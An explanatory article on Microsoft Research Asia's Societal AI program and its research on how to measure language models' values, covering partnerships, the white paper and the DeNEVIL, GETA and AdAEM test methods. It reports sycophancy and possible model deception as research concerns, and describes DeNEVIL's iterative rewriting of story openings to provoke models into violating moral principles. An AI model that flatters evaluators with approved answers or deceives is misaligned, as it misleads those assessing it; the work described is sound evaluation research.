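# Microsoft Research Asia's Societal AI program and its work on the values of language models

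## The program, its white paper and its academic partners

Societal AI is a research program at Microsoft Research Asia. Computer scientists there work with psychologists, sociologists, lawyers and philosophers to study how artificial intelligence affects society and how the social sciences can help test AI systems and shape their behavior. In one of its projects, the Value Compass, the researchers ask which values language models have, which they should have and how to give the models those values.

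A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can write a reply to a user's text, called the prompt. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models familiar to the public. Value alignment means making an AI system's behavior fit chosen human values. Someone must choose those values, and people disagree about them both between and within countries, so alignment is partly a political and philosophical problem.

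Microsoft Research Asia, one of Microsoft's research laboratories, lists offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver (Microsoft Research Asia, 2023). Lidong Zhou is its managing director. Xing Xie, the assistant managing director, heads the group behind Societal AI, and a podcast notice from the lab still introduced him as a deputy head in March 2026. Beibei Shi, a research program manager, handles the program's collaborations. The program's web page, Microsoft Research's *Societal AI* (2023), listed six researchers after a revision in June 2026: Jianxun Lian, Fangzhao Wu, Jing Yao, Xiaoyuan Yi, Haotian Li and Yang Ou. Xie and Shi are not on that list, although the page gives Shi as the contact for prospective partners.

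### From recommendation systems to ChatGPT

The program grew out of work on recommendation systems, the software that picks articles, videos or products for each user based on that user's past choices. According to *Societal AI*, the Microsoft Research blog post that introduced the program's white paper, researchers at the lab began finding social risks in these systems nearly a decade ago. One was the echo chamber, in which a system that learns from clicks keeps showing people more of what they have clicked on, and so the same views. Another was polarization, the deepening of divisions between groups. The researchers then moved on to privacy, fairness and transparency.

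In October 2022 the lab held a workshop for experts in computer science, psychology, sociology and law, which led to several lasting collaborations, including the Value Compass. A series of lectures on "responsible AI" followed. Wan Xiaohong, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, gave the first on November 21, 2022, on how to judge whether people are accountable for what they do. Wan argued that much human behavior is fast and intuitive, and that the reasons people give for it afterwards are often vague, biased or unfounded. This bears on a difficulty the lab would soon meet with machines, which is that asking about motives is a poor way to learn them. Xie and Yi attended the lecture, and the discussion turned to whether moral decisions come from fast or deliberate thinking.

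ChatGPT came out nine days later. The lab's contacts with social scientists therefore predate the product that made their subject urgent, though only by weeks. The main change after November 2022 was the topic. That winter's speakers discussed the fairness and robustness of machine learning in general. By May 2023 sociologists were discussing ChatGPT by name at a closed-door meeting, whose program appears in Microsoft Research Asia's *The Workshop on AI's impact on Society and Advancements in Technology* (2023).

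Two keynotes at that meeting addressed very different questions. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, spoke on inequality. Yu Xie argued that technology builds on itself and that large populations speed it up, which favors China and the United States and may widen the gap between them and other countries. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, spoke on what happens when scientific insight and practical skill move into machines faster than people can understand them. Evans proposed treating AI systems as alien intelligences instead of imitation humans, and building diverse ones that can audit and balance each other. The white paper includes both questions about AI's effect on the world, which was Yu Xie's subject, and questions about how to build it, which Evans also addressed.

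### The white paper

Shi, Li and Xie, with the wider Societal AI team, published the white paper, *Societal AI: Research Challenges and Opportunities*, in March 2025 as Microsoft technical report MSR-TR-2025-12. In the abstract, they present it as a research agenda that draws on computer science, psychology, law, sociology and philosophy.

The white paper reports no new experiment. In an interview for Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts*, Xie said that the team had built the paper around ten questions instead of a research method, and had developed the questions through long discussion with social scientists and computer scientists. Xie gave the paper three purposes: to record what the lab had learned in the thirty months since ChatGPT, to guide later research, and to open communication with other disciplines. The paper therefore describes what the program intends, and any evidence that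 its methods work has to come from the separate research papers.

Three principles stand at the head of the agenda. Microsoft Research defines them as follows:

- **Harmony:** AI should keep conflict low and build trust, so that people accept it.
- **Synergy:** AI should complement human abilities, so that people and machines together achieve what neither could alone.
- **Resilience:** AI should be robust, and should adapt as society and technology change.

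These principles are so broad that they settle little, though few people would object to them. Harmony is the most debatable because, as stated, it ties trust to acceptance, which is also what a seller of AI wants. Trust is good when a system deserves it, but a company can raise people's trust in a product without making the product more reliable. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can measure how reliable or fair a system is, which is the subject of several of the ten questions.

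Xie described the questions as running in two directions, from AI to society and from social science to AI. Four of them fit the first description:

- How will AI change the way people think, learn and create?
- What will it do to work, to collaboration and to business around the world?
- How will it change the methods of the social sciences, and what might researchers discover with it?
- How should regulation develop, so that it governs AI responsibly and helps countries to cooperate?

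The other six are problems in AI itself, where the team hopes for help from the social sciences:

- How can developers align AI with human values and ethical principles that differ from one group to another?
- How can they make it fair and inclusive across cultures, regions and demographic groups?
- How can they keep it safe, reliable and controllable as it grows more autonomous?
- How can anyone evaluate its abilities on tasks and in settings that nobody foresaw?
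- How can researchers make its decisions easier to interpret?
- How should people and AI work together so that human abilities gain from it?

Some topics could go in either list, including fairness and collaboration between people and AI. Fairness is both a property of a system and a matter of how people are treated when others use the system on them.

Xie describes help from three fields. Philosophers worked with the lab to state human values in a form that researchers can apply to a model. The lab also took ideas for evaluation from psychometrics, the science of measuring traits and abilities that cannot be observed directly. Psychologists infer intelligence or conscientiousness, for example, from answers to many test items, after checking that the items measure the intended trait and give stable results. AI researchers face a similar problem when they want to know whether a model can reason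 or what it prioritizes. With sociologists, the lab studied the effects of AI on education and social systems.

The program gives some of the ten questions more weight than others. On its page, Microsoft Research's *Societal AI*, the team says it has devoted itself to evaluation, alignment with diverse values, and safety, all of which come from the second list. Further down, it lists the effects of AI on society, interpretability, and personalized AI as directions it is "also actively exploring". This order is a little surprising for a program called Societal AI, but it suits a laboratory of computer scientists, who can build an evaluation method themselves but would need partners to study a labor market.

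Xie acknowledged that working with such partners was difficult. Social scientists and AI researchers "speak different languages", he said in the interview, and work at a different pace. A study in sociology may take years, by which time the model it examined is no longer in use. Xie listed reconciling the two timetables and training people who know both fields well among the unsolved problems.

Microsoft Research Asia's *Societal AI* prints two endorsements alongside the white paper. One is from Zhou, the lab's managing director. The other is from Evans, a distinguished sociologist, who calls the paper "a critical first step" and singles out its attention to cultural differences, human cognition and social structures. Microsoft Research describes Evans as a "research collaborator", and he gave a keynote at the May 2023 workshop and lectured to the program again in September 2024, so he is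 not an outside reviewer. His praise is good evidence that a leading social scientist finds the collaboration worth his time, but weaker evidence about the quality of the agenda.

### How the partnerships work

Joint projects with university researchers are the most substantial form of partnership. Microsoft Research lists seven in its main group, with ten scholars.

| Scholars | University | Subject of the project |
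|---|---|---|
| Fang Luo; Luning Sun | Beijing Normal University; Cambridge | Bringing together the assessment of human abilities and of large models |
| Tianguang Meng | Tsinghua University | Effects of LLMs on occupations in China |
| Rui Guo and Haijun Jin | Renmin University of China | Getting LLMs to comply better with the law |
| JinYeong Bak | Sungkyunkwan University | Generating arguments that fit human values |
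| Yong Lim and Sangchul Park | Seoul National University | Stereotypes in language models |
| Steven Euijong Whang | Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology | Privacy, fairness and robustness together |
| Masashi Sugiyama | University of Tokyo | Machine learning that withstands poor data |

Seven of the ten academic partners come from law, psychology, psychometrics or political science, so the program's claim to be interdisciplinary holds for its choice of partners. Four of the ten work in China, four in South Korea, one in Japan and one in Britain. Nobody in the group is from South Asia, Africa or Latin America, so its cultural range is narrower than the phrase "diverse human values" might suggest.

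Visiting scholars come through a scheme called StarTrack. Applicants must hold a faculty post at a university that collaborates with Microsoft Research and have received their doctorate within the past seven years. Scholars spend three months at the lab full-time, though a committee may let them do one month remotely. They work on Microsoft's internal projects and use the company's computing power, tools and data. This access matters most for academics in this field because experiments on large models are expensive.

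Societal AI is one of the themes open to these visitors. Three earlier scholars on the program page worked on different topics: Xu Chen of Renmin University on simulating societies with language models, Weiran Huang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University on a mathematical measure for evaluating models, and Linus Huang, from the humanities at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, on alignment that adapts to the user.

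Two more came in 2025, and Microsoft Research Asia has described their stays in an article meant to attract the next year's applicants. Yupeng Li of Hong Kong Baptist University stayed for nearly six months and worked with Xie and Wu on the trustworthiness of language models. They asked how to detect and reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that models produce in a confident tone. They also asked whether a model's values shift, or whether it begins to deceive, when developers give it human-like attributes. Their third question was whether an assistant stays reliable and safe over long periods of use, especially in extreme cases that involve children, ethics or public safety. Li said they had deliberately avoided studying faults that might easily disappear in the next model.

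Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University spent three months working with Xie and Yi on the science of evaluation. Xiao began with the problem that most researchers who test a model publish only its final score. They discard its answers to the individual questions, and few check whether the test is reliable or measures what they say it measures. Psychologists run such checks on item-level data, which records who gave which answer to which question. Nobody can tell from a total score alone whether two questions measure the same ability or whether one is faulty.

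Xiao and Yi therefore began to build a large database of models' answers. They collected existing records from open-source projects, filled gaps with new runs, and asked other researchers to donate old data. Xiao compared it to "picking up all the answer sheets the world has thrown away". Researchers could also use the database to find where methods borrowed from psychology fail. Test theory developed around human test-takers, and a statistical model that describes millions of students may fit a few dozen language models badly, particularly if the language models were trained on much the same text. The lab says that interest and contributions are growing, but gives no figures.

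Li's stay also shows how the joint internships work. He recommended one of his doctoral students for an internship at the lab, and the student remained after Li left. The collaboration now continues through weekly meetings and repeated experiments. Xie also mentioned jointly supervised interns as a way of finding common ground between disciplines. This is sensible, because a student with a supervisor in each discipline has to learn both vocabularies.

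The lab sets the problems for the AI and Society Fellows scheme. Two legal scholars, Ryan Whalen of the University of Hong Kong and Rita Matulionyte of Macquarie University in Australia, are the fellows working on copyright protection for users' data in the age of language models.

Giving a lecture is the least demanding way for a partner to take part. The lab hosted sixteen lectures between November 2022 and July 2025, and some of the speakers disagreed with common practice in the field or in government. Sangchul Park, one of the Seoul lawyers, argued in May 2023 against general AI laws such as the European Union's, which was then a draft. Park saw no reason to impose the same duties on self-driving cars, which can injure people, hiring systems, which can discriminate, and text generators, which can infringe copyright. Bernard Koch, a sociologist at Chicago, argued in June 2025 that ranking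 AI systems by accuracy on standard tests had helped deep learning crowd out alternatives that might have been easier to understand. Evans's 2024 lecture was about using language models as stand-ins for human subjects. He listed nine traits that make the models less accurate stand-ins, including a lean toward socially acceptable answers and too little variety among simulated people. Those two faults would distort a survey of a model's values just as much as a simulated opinion poll.

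Several people have taken part in more than one of these schemes. Meng lectured in March 2023, sat on a panel that May and has a joint project. Yu Xie, Evans and Koch each took part in the 2023 workshop and later returned to lecture. The network is international, but a fairly small group of people who know the lab well is at its center.

South Korea's science ministry funds the newest arrangement, providing 3 billion won for 25 to 30 joint projects in 2026, or roughly 100 to 120 million won each. In December 2025 Microsoft invited Korean universities to propose projects through its *마이크로소프트연구소와 공동연구협력을 위한 프로젝트 모집 공고* (a call for projects in joint research with Microsoft Research). Microsoft chooses the themes and matches each project with one of its experts. Master's and doctoral students from the Korean universities spend 180 days at Microsoft Research, twice as long as a StarTrack visitor.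 Societal AI is the fifth of 24 themes, most of which concern robots, agents and computing systems. Under it Microsoft lists the white paper's topics of human cognition, safety, alignment, social science methods and evaluation, but not fairness, work or regulation.

### ADeLe: predicting performance from what a task demands

The program has borrowed most from psychology in its work on evaluation. AI tests usually produce a single score, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly. A hospital or school considering the model learns little from that score, because its own tasks may require different abilities. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València and the University of Cambridge, made this point to the lab in July 2024. He distinguished capability, what a system is able to do, from performance, how it did on one occasion. He said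 evaluators should ask whether a system will work under the conditions of its intended use, rather than whether it is accurate or safe in general. His project with the lab treats evaluation as a prediction problem.

ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and Xie introduced on Microsoft Research's blog (*微软研究院博客*), is a method built on that idea. The evaluator first breaks a task down into the abilities it requires. A question about whether two drugs are safe together, for instance, might require specialist knowledge, careful reading and several steps of reasoning, whereas a riddle might require a good deal of reasoning and almost no knowledge. Once the evaluator knows the demands of many tasks, a model's successes and failures on them show where it is strong and weak. If it fails mostly on tasks that demand a lot of reasoning, and copes well with demanding questions of fact, its weakness is reasoning. The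 evaluator can compare that profile with the demands of a new task to forecast whether the model will manage it and to explain the forecast, which a total score can't do.

Such a forecast depends on how well the task has been analyzed. If the analysis omits an ability the task requires, the model may fail where the method predicts success, and the explanation will be wrong as well. Zhou and Xie claim only that the method "has the potential" to give a clearer way of evaluating models and predicting their performance.

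Abilities are also easier to measure than values. A question about drug safety has a correct answer, so researchers can mark a model's response right or wrong. There may be no correct answer when a model has to choose between honesty and kindness, and a researcher who wants to measure a model's values must first decide what it would mean for a model to have them.

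## What it means to say that a language model has values

The Value Compass researchers use "values" to mean tendencies that they infer from a model's answers across many situations. People judge each other's values in a similar way. A friend can tell, without asking, that someone who keeps a safe job, takes the same holiday every year and fixes their mortgage rate gives security a lot of weight. If a model's advice about jobs, holidays and mortgages also favors security, the model values security in the program's sense. A model's value orientation is the whole pattern of such priorities.

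Huang (2025), at Anthropic, similarly defines a value as any normative consideration that seems to influence a model's reply to a subjective question. Huang judges this from the replies alone and makes no claim about the model's inner workings. Huang found 3,307 distinct values in real conversations using this definition.

Having such a tendency is different from knowing which answer people approve of, just as a student can pass an ethics exam and still act unethically. It is also different from stating a value on request, because a model's reply "I value honesty" is one more answer, which may not match its others. Having values involves much more for a person, who cares about them and feels guilty when betraying them. The program's definition does not require that kind of caring, and its tests could not detect it.

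### Four lists of values

Researchers need a list of values to score a model against. The program uses four lists, with 27 dimensions in total. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes them in its account of the program's public platform.

| List | Dimensions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Basic values | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence, universalism | 10 |
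| Moral foundations | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity | 5 |
| Values derived from models | Self-competent, user-oriented, social, idealistic, professional, ethical | 6 |
| Safety | Six domains of harm, including malicious use | 6 |

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed the ten basic values as motives that people everywhere share but rank differently. Self-direction, for instance, means independent thought and choice, while conformity means holding back from acts that would upset others or break social norms. In his theory, some values support each other and others conflict. The moral foundations, from the theory of Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, cover only morality. One of them, sanctity, concerns purity and disgust.

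The safety list consists of categories of harm, while the other lists consist of motives or ideals. The 27 scores therefore don't represent 27 separate values, and some overlap. Care, for example, is close to benevolence.

### A list drawn from the models themselves

The six model-derived dimensions come from a method called ValueLex. In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked whether models have values that lists of human values miss. They started from the lexical hypothesis in personality psychology, which holds that the traits that matter most to a group become single words in its language, and assumed that it applies to models as well.

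The researchers created 525 "respondents" from more than 30 models by varying settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Each respondent received 15 prompts asking for the words that best describe its values. The answers contained 43,884 words, which the researchers reduced to 197 distinct terms. They then used a statistical method called factor analysis to find terms that tended to occur in the same answers, and grouped the results by similarity of meaning. GPT-4 named each group.

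The values fell into three dimensions, each with two parts. Competence covers a model's own abilities (self-competent) and its usefulness to people (user-oriented). Character covers friendliness and empathy (social) and lofty principles such as altruism and freedom (idealistic). Integrity covers professional conduct, such as confidentiality, and basic ethical principles, such as justice.

Biedma and colleagues give two main reasons to doubt that lists of human values suit language models. First, some human values hardly apply to a system without a religion, a culture or a life of its own. In their example, a model asked about sanctity replies that it has no inherent sacredness, and offers accuracy, objectivity and respect instead. Second, the values relate to each other differently. A person's drive for achievement may conflict with benevolence, but the researchers found no such conflict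 between competence and character in the models.

One weakness of the method is that eight of the 15 prompts address the respondent as an LLM or a language model. A system trained to be a helpful assistant will naturally answer such a prompt with words that describe that role, such as "accuracy" and "helpful". The results for base models, which have had no training in following instructions or behaving well, support this reading. Those models produced 564 distinct terms in only 11,652 words, including family, faith and money, and the terms fell into four groups that resemble Schwartz's. The machine-like list therefore seems to come from the later training. Biedma and colleagues accept much of this, since they write that the models' values "reflect explicit human expectations".

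*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) arrives at a rival list of five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Only self-competence appears by name in both lists. If models had a value system of their own, two word-based methods should find roughly the same one. So far they have not, which is a further reason to doubt that models have such a system.

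### The argument against questionnaires

Most early tests of models' values were discriminative, meaning that they offered a model set answers and recorded which one it chose. Some asked whether an action was acceptable. Others were questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Denevil*, argued against both kinds, in steps that run roughly as follows:

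1. A test of values should measure value conformity, which is how far a model's own behavior fits a value.
2. A discriminative test records only which answer the model selects.
3. A model can select the approved answer without behaving accordingly. The test may have been in its training data, or it may have learned to give users the answers they like, a habit called sycophancy.
4. A high score therefore shows at most that the model knows the approved answer.

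They add that a low score is also ambiguous, because a weak model may have misunderstood the question. They propose generative evaluation instead, in which the tester describes a situation, lets the model write freely and judges what it writes.

Yao and colleagues put the difference into two formulas. The discriminative score of model $i$ on value $v$ is

$$s_i^v = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X^v}\left[\,p_i(y^* \mid x)\,\right]$$

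Here $X^v$ is the set of test questions about the value, $x$ is one of them and $y^*$ is the answer that the testers count as correct. The score is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, averaged over the questions. The generative score is

$$s_i^v \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X^v}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_i(y \mid x)}\left[\,F(x, y)\,\right]$$

Now $x$ is a situation, $y$ is the model's reply to it, and $F$ is a separate system that rates how far the reply expresses the value. The score is the average rating over many situations and replies. It depends on $F$ instead of the correct answer $y^*$, so any mistake in $F$ becomes a mistake in the score.

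Step 3 is plausible, and the same problem affects surveys of people. But the discriminative formula fits some questionnaires badly, because a question about how much someone cares about tradition has no correct answer. Duan and colleagues encounter this problem when ChatGPT agrees that men and women have different roles to play in society. They read the agreement as a sign that the model has learned human preferences well, but plenty of people would call it the wrong answer. A better objection to such surveys is that self-description may not match behavior. This problem partly applies to free writing too, because a model that has learned what people approve of can also write an essay they would approve of.

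Yao and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-Chat, using the five moral foundations. Both models scored so high on moral judgments and the questionnaire that there was little difference between them. Both scored much lower on open-ended prompts. Duan and colleagues had found a similar drop in 2023. By their measure of how often a model's writing violates a principle, the rate was 70 percent for ChatGPT and 78 percent for Llama-2-70B-Chat. These rates correspond to conformity scores of about 30 and 22 out of 100.

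The lower scores don't establish that the test has better validity, meaning that it measures more of what it should, though Duan and colleagues take them as a sign of it. They had refined their prompts to draw out violations, so the scores measure behavior under provocation and may reveal little about ordinary use. The prompts are also openings of short stories, and a theft in a story is poor evidence that its writer approves of stealing. GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT, and one of the researchers' guesses is that GPT-4 writes more elaborate stories, with more room for misdeeds. Oddly, Llama-2-70B-Chat, despite its safety training, did no better than the small base model LLaMA-7B, at 77 percent. Either the training had little effect on the model's storytelling or the prompts overrode its effect. The comparison does show that a model can score almost perfectly on a questionnaire and still write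 stories containing a great deal of bad behavior.

### What psychometrics would require

Three of the program's partners, Fang Luo, Luning Sun and José Hernández-Orallo, co-wrote *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). They propose a better standard than how high a system scores, arguing that evaluators should measure constructs, the underlying traits that explain many kinds of behavior. The aim, as with ADeLe, is to predict how a system will handle untested tasks. Measures of personality, for example, predict people's health, family relationships and job satisfaction.

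Their procedure has three stages. Researchers first identify a construct, either from theory or from patterns in data, as Biedma's group did with its word lists. They then write test items that depend on this construct and as little as possible on anything else. Finally, they check that the test is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when they repeat it or use an equivalent version. They also check that it is valid, meaning that its scores correlate with those of related tests, do not correlate with those of unrelated ones, and predict something outside the test. By this standard, open-ended prompts are better than questionnaires only if they better predict what a model does elsewhere. The comparison on GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-Chat does not show whether they do.

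Wang and colleagues also warn against giving language models human tests without adapting them. Reversing the order of the questions hardly affects people but can change a model's answers substantially. It is also unclear what counts as a respondent, since 500 runs of a model might represent 500 people or one person answering 500 times. They suggest looking at how much the answers vary, because a small spread resembles one person's changing moods and a large one resembles a population. The 525 respondents in ValueLex were about 30 models under different settings, so the sample may have been less varied than its size suggests.

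### One question about teaching

Yao and colleagues use an example to show that their scores match models' behavior. A prompt compares experiential teaching, in which pupils learn by doing, with traditional structured teaching. OpenAI's o3-mini recommended experiential teaching because it encourages creativity and critical thinking. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, preferred standardized lessons, which are predictable and give pupils the basic knowledge. According to the platform's scores, o3-mini prioritizes self-direction and stimulation, while DeepSeek-R1 prioritizes conformity. The researchers conclude that this match validates their results.

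A difference in values may explain the models' different answers, but a difference in beliefs could explain them equally well. Which method teaches children more is partly a factual question, and two teachers who both value independent thinking can disagree about whether pupils need drills first. The models may also have answered for pupils of different ages. Or the difference may be chance, since a model's answer can change from one run to the next or with a slight change in wording. Some agreement between the example and the platform's scores was likely anyway, because the researchers chose the example and the scores come from replies of this kind.

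Their second example has the same difficulty. The question was whether Charlemagne's legal reforms made society more stable. o3-mini's reply stressed shared responsibility and empathy, while Gemini-2.0-Pro's stressed obedience and royal authority. Yao and colleagues read the first reply as expressing universalism and benevolence, and the second as expressing power. But a historian can think that royal authority held an empire together without admiring that authority.

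A tester could distinguish between these explanations by rewording the prompt, telling both models that the evidence favors one method, or asking about another subject, such as dress codes or dissent at work. If DeepSeek-R1 still leaned toward conformity in all these tests, a value would be the simplest explanation.

### Stability and action

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), who work outside the program, looked for that kind of persistence in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*. They used the Q-sort, a method in which respondents rank statements against one another and so cannot endorse everything. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number of places in each. Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 240 sorts.

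Some models sorted the statements much more consistently than others. The average correlation between repeated sorts was about 0.47 for GPT-5.1 and 1.00, or perfect repetition, for two Qwen models. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at the lower temperature and 0.30 at the higher, which is low for a stable set of priorities. But perfect repetition is weak evidence of stable priorities, because a model that returned the statements in the order it received them would also achieve it.

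The models also resembled the people only weakly. Zheng and colleagues found three shared viewpoints among their human participants, and the highest correlation between any model's average ranking and any of these viewpoints was 0.33. A more elaborate comparison, of how the statements relate to each other, also gave low figures, but it deserves less weight because it compares differences between people with differences between runs of a single model.

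In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Each model's answers varied around a stable center, which they call the model's values. An average of thousands of answers may therefore be a better guide to those values than a handful. The models were also close to one another and apart from human populations. Most were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other.

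Models may not act on the values they state. To test this, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, paired each of 12 countries with each of 11 topics to make 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions. They asked the models how far they agreed with each value and, in a separate task, had them choose between the two actions.

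The paper reports a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. Its main measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the models' averages ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. But this measure leaves out the cases in which a model both endorsed a value and chose the matching action, which were the majority. Across all pairs, statement and choice conflicted only 14 to 19 percent of the time. A model that rejected a random quarter of the values in each task would have had conflicts in about 38 percent of pairs, so for most of these models the statements did help predict the choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a special case because in 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it, which may only mean that it tends to pick the affirmative option.

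Shen and colleagues partly concede that choosing between two written actions is still a multiple-choice test. Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In one, a model rejected "social power" at work in India and then chose to delegate tasks and hold a team to its deadlines, which many managers do without wanting power.

In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer to real action by testing agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps. They built 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks, each with an unstated conflict between two values. They ran 14 models in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Another language model then judged everything the agent had done, using scoring guides that psychologists had checked.

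The models were much alike here too. Care or loyalty ranked first among the moral foundations for 11 of the 14 models, and authority or purity ranked last for 10. In the program's own work, Yao and colleagues treat nearly equal scores for DeepSeek-R1 and an American model as a fault in an ordinary fixed test, and their item generator searches for questions that bring out differences. If the models are in fact similar, such a search will make them look more different than they are in general use.

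Dong and colleagues also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and each model's priorities differed between the two forms. Changing the agent harness also shifted these priorities. A values profile based on a model's written answers, even open-ended ones, may therefore not describe an agent built on the same model.

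## How the program tests models for their values

To test models for their values, the researchers generate situations, collect the models' replies, identify the values in those replies and combine the results into scores. They have built three tools for generating situations, called DeNEVIL, GETA and AdAEM, and one for identifying values, called CLAVE. An online platform, Value Compass Benchmarks, combines these parts.

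The program's researchers generate test situations because fixed tests go out of date. The questions may leak into a model's training data or become too easy. For example, each new version of OpenAI's GPT models produced less toxic text on one well-known older test, but the models still produced plenty of it on newer tests.

### Searching for weak points

Duan and colleagues presented DeNEVIL at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It starts from a moral principle, such as not discriminating by nationality, and a short story in which someone breaks it. ChatGPT splits the story into an opening and an ending. The researchers then get the model under test to write endings that break the principle, and keep the worst of those that still fit the opening. Next they revise the opening so that the model is more likely to write such endings without being told to. After three rounds they have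 an opening that reads like ordinary fiction but tends to make the model write an ending that breaks the principle.

The researchers produced 2,397 openings for 522 principles and collected ten continuations of each from 27 models. A classifier, a smaller model trained for this one task, judged whether each continuation broke the principle. Openings written with one model also led others to break the principles. Even those from Vicuna, a much weaker model than ChatGPT, led ChatGPT to violations, though fewer. The collection is therefore easy to reuse, but once published it is a fixed test and will go out of date like the others unless someone keeps running the search.

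### Matching the difficulty to the model

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Raising the Bar*, took the idea for GETA from computerized exams that give a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Such exams rely on item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of the questions on the same scale. In GETA, value conformity takes the place of ability. The probability that model $i$ gives an acceptable reply to question $j$ is

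$$p(y_{i,j}=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-c_j(a_i-b_j)\right)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's value conformity, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $c_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply the probability rises as conformity increases. When $a_i$ equals $b_j$, the probability is one half. Testers learn the most from questions at that level, because they could have predicted the reply to a much easier or harder one.

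An ordinary adaptive exam picks questions from a fixed stock, and a strong enough model will exhaust the hard ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to write new questions at a requested difficulty. In each of ten rounds, they estimated a model's conformity, generated 100 questions at about that level and used the replies of all eight models in the study to measure each question's actual difficulty. They used the ten questions closest to the requested difficulty for the next estimate, and trained the small model further on those that missed by a wide margin. The small model learned to write questions harder than any in the original stock of 15,000 items on social bias, ethics and toxicity.

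The new method changed some results drastically. On social bias, Llama-2-7B-Chat came last of the eight models in the static test and first in GETA. The researchers found bias in 40 percent of the 7B model's replies and 81 percent of those from the larger Llama-2-70B-Chat. They suspect that the larger model follows instructions too well and chooses between two options even when both are biased. If so, the score partly measures how readily a model refuses to answer.

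A model could also fail one of the generated questions without any prejudice against immigrants. In the question, a man wakes up in hospital after a car accident, and the model must fill two gaps with either "injuries" and "immigrant" or "health" and "US-born". Only "injuries" makes sense after a car accident, so a model could choose the first pair for that reason alone. With the researchers' estimates for GPT-4 and this question, the formula gives a 9 percent chance of an acceptable reply, and GPT-4 failed all four times.

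To check validity, Jiang and colleagues correlated GETA's scores with public safety leaderboards and with two sets of questions that GETA had not used. They rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1, which makes them look higher than ordinary correlations. Ordinary adaptive testing scored 0.759 overall. A better statistical model, still using the fixed stock of questions, raised this to 0.859, and adding the question writer raised it to 0.875, so most of the improvement came from the statistical model. The researchers argue that two of their three comparisons use old questions, which can't show the benefit of new ones. On the leaderboards alone, the question writer raised the score slightly more, from 0.864 to 0.890, but with only eight models a difference that small could be chance.

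### Looking for questions that divide the models

GETA has to mark every reply as acceptable or not. This works for toxicity, but not for questions with no right answer, such as whether security matters more than adventure. *AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for controversial questions that bring out different values in different models.

The researchers began with 1,535 general topics, such as overwork. Four cheaper models helped turn these into sharper questions, and nine models, including some from American, Chinese and European companies, answered them so the researchers could measure how much the answers differed. The search focused mostly on topics that had already produced divisive questions. It ended with 12,310 questions based on Schwartz's ten basic values. A longer search finds more divisive questions but covers fewer topics, so the researchers had to choose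 when to stop.

The models that help write the questions affect which places and events come up. Mistral-Large, from France, produced no questions about Australia. GLM-4, a Chinese model, produced relatively few about the United States, the European Union or, more surprisingly, China. Newer models also have training data about later events, and GPT-4o contributed a question about German protests against arms shipments to Ukraine. Recent topics reduce the risk that a tested model has memorized the question, but a model with no information about an event may give a vague reply, which the test could wrongly count as a difference in values.

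The platform has a similar aim. Yao and colleagues state the objective for its item generator as

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta(x)}\Big\{(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}\big[p_1(v\mid x),\dots,p_M(v\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{P}}\,I_p(v,y\mid x)\Big\}$$

The generator $q_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ are adjusted in training, writes a question $x$. The distribution $p_i(v\mid x)$ represents the pattern of values that model $i$ shows when it answers $x$. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the $M$ models under test, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

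- **Informativeness**, the term with $\mathcal{D}$, measures how far the models' patterns differ. It is zero when all the patterns are the same, so it rewards questions that separate the models.
- **Value elicitation**, the term with $I_p$, measures how much a reply $y$ reveals about values. It rewards questions that bring values out and discourages neutral ones, such as questions about science.

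For instance, a question about the boiling point of water would score nothing on either term. Asking whether cruelty is wrong would bring out nearly the same values from every model. Asking whether a town should close its center to cars might score well on both terms. Yao and colleagues note that the terms also limit each other, because the models would look identical if every reply expressed every value. When a new model comes out, the researchers can add it to the set and run the search again.

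AdAEM uses a different second term, which rewards a gap between the values in the replies and those in the question's wording. This makes it less likely that the models are just echoing the question.

### Reading values in the replies

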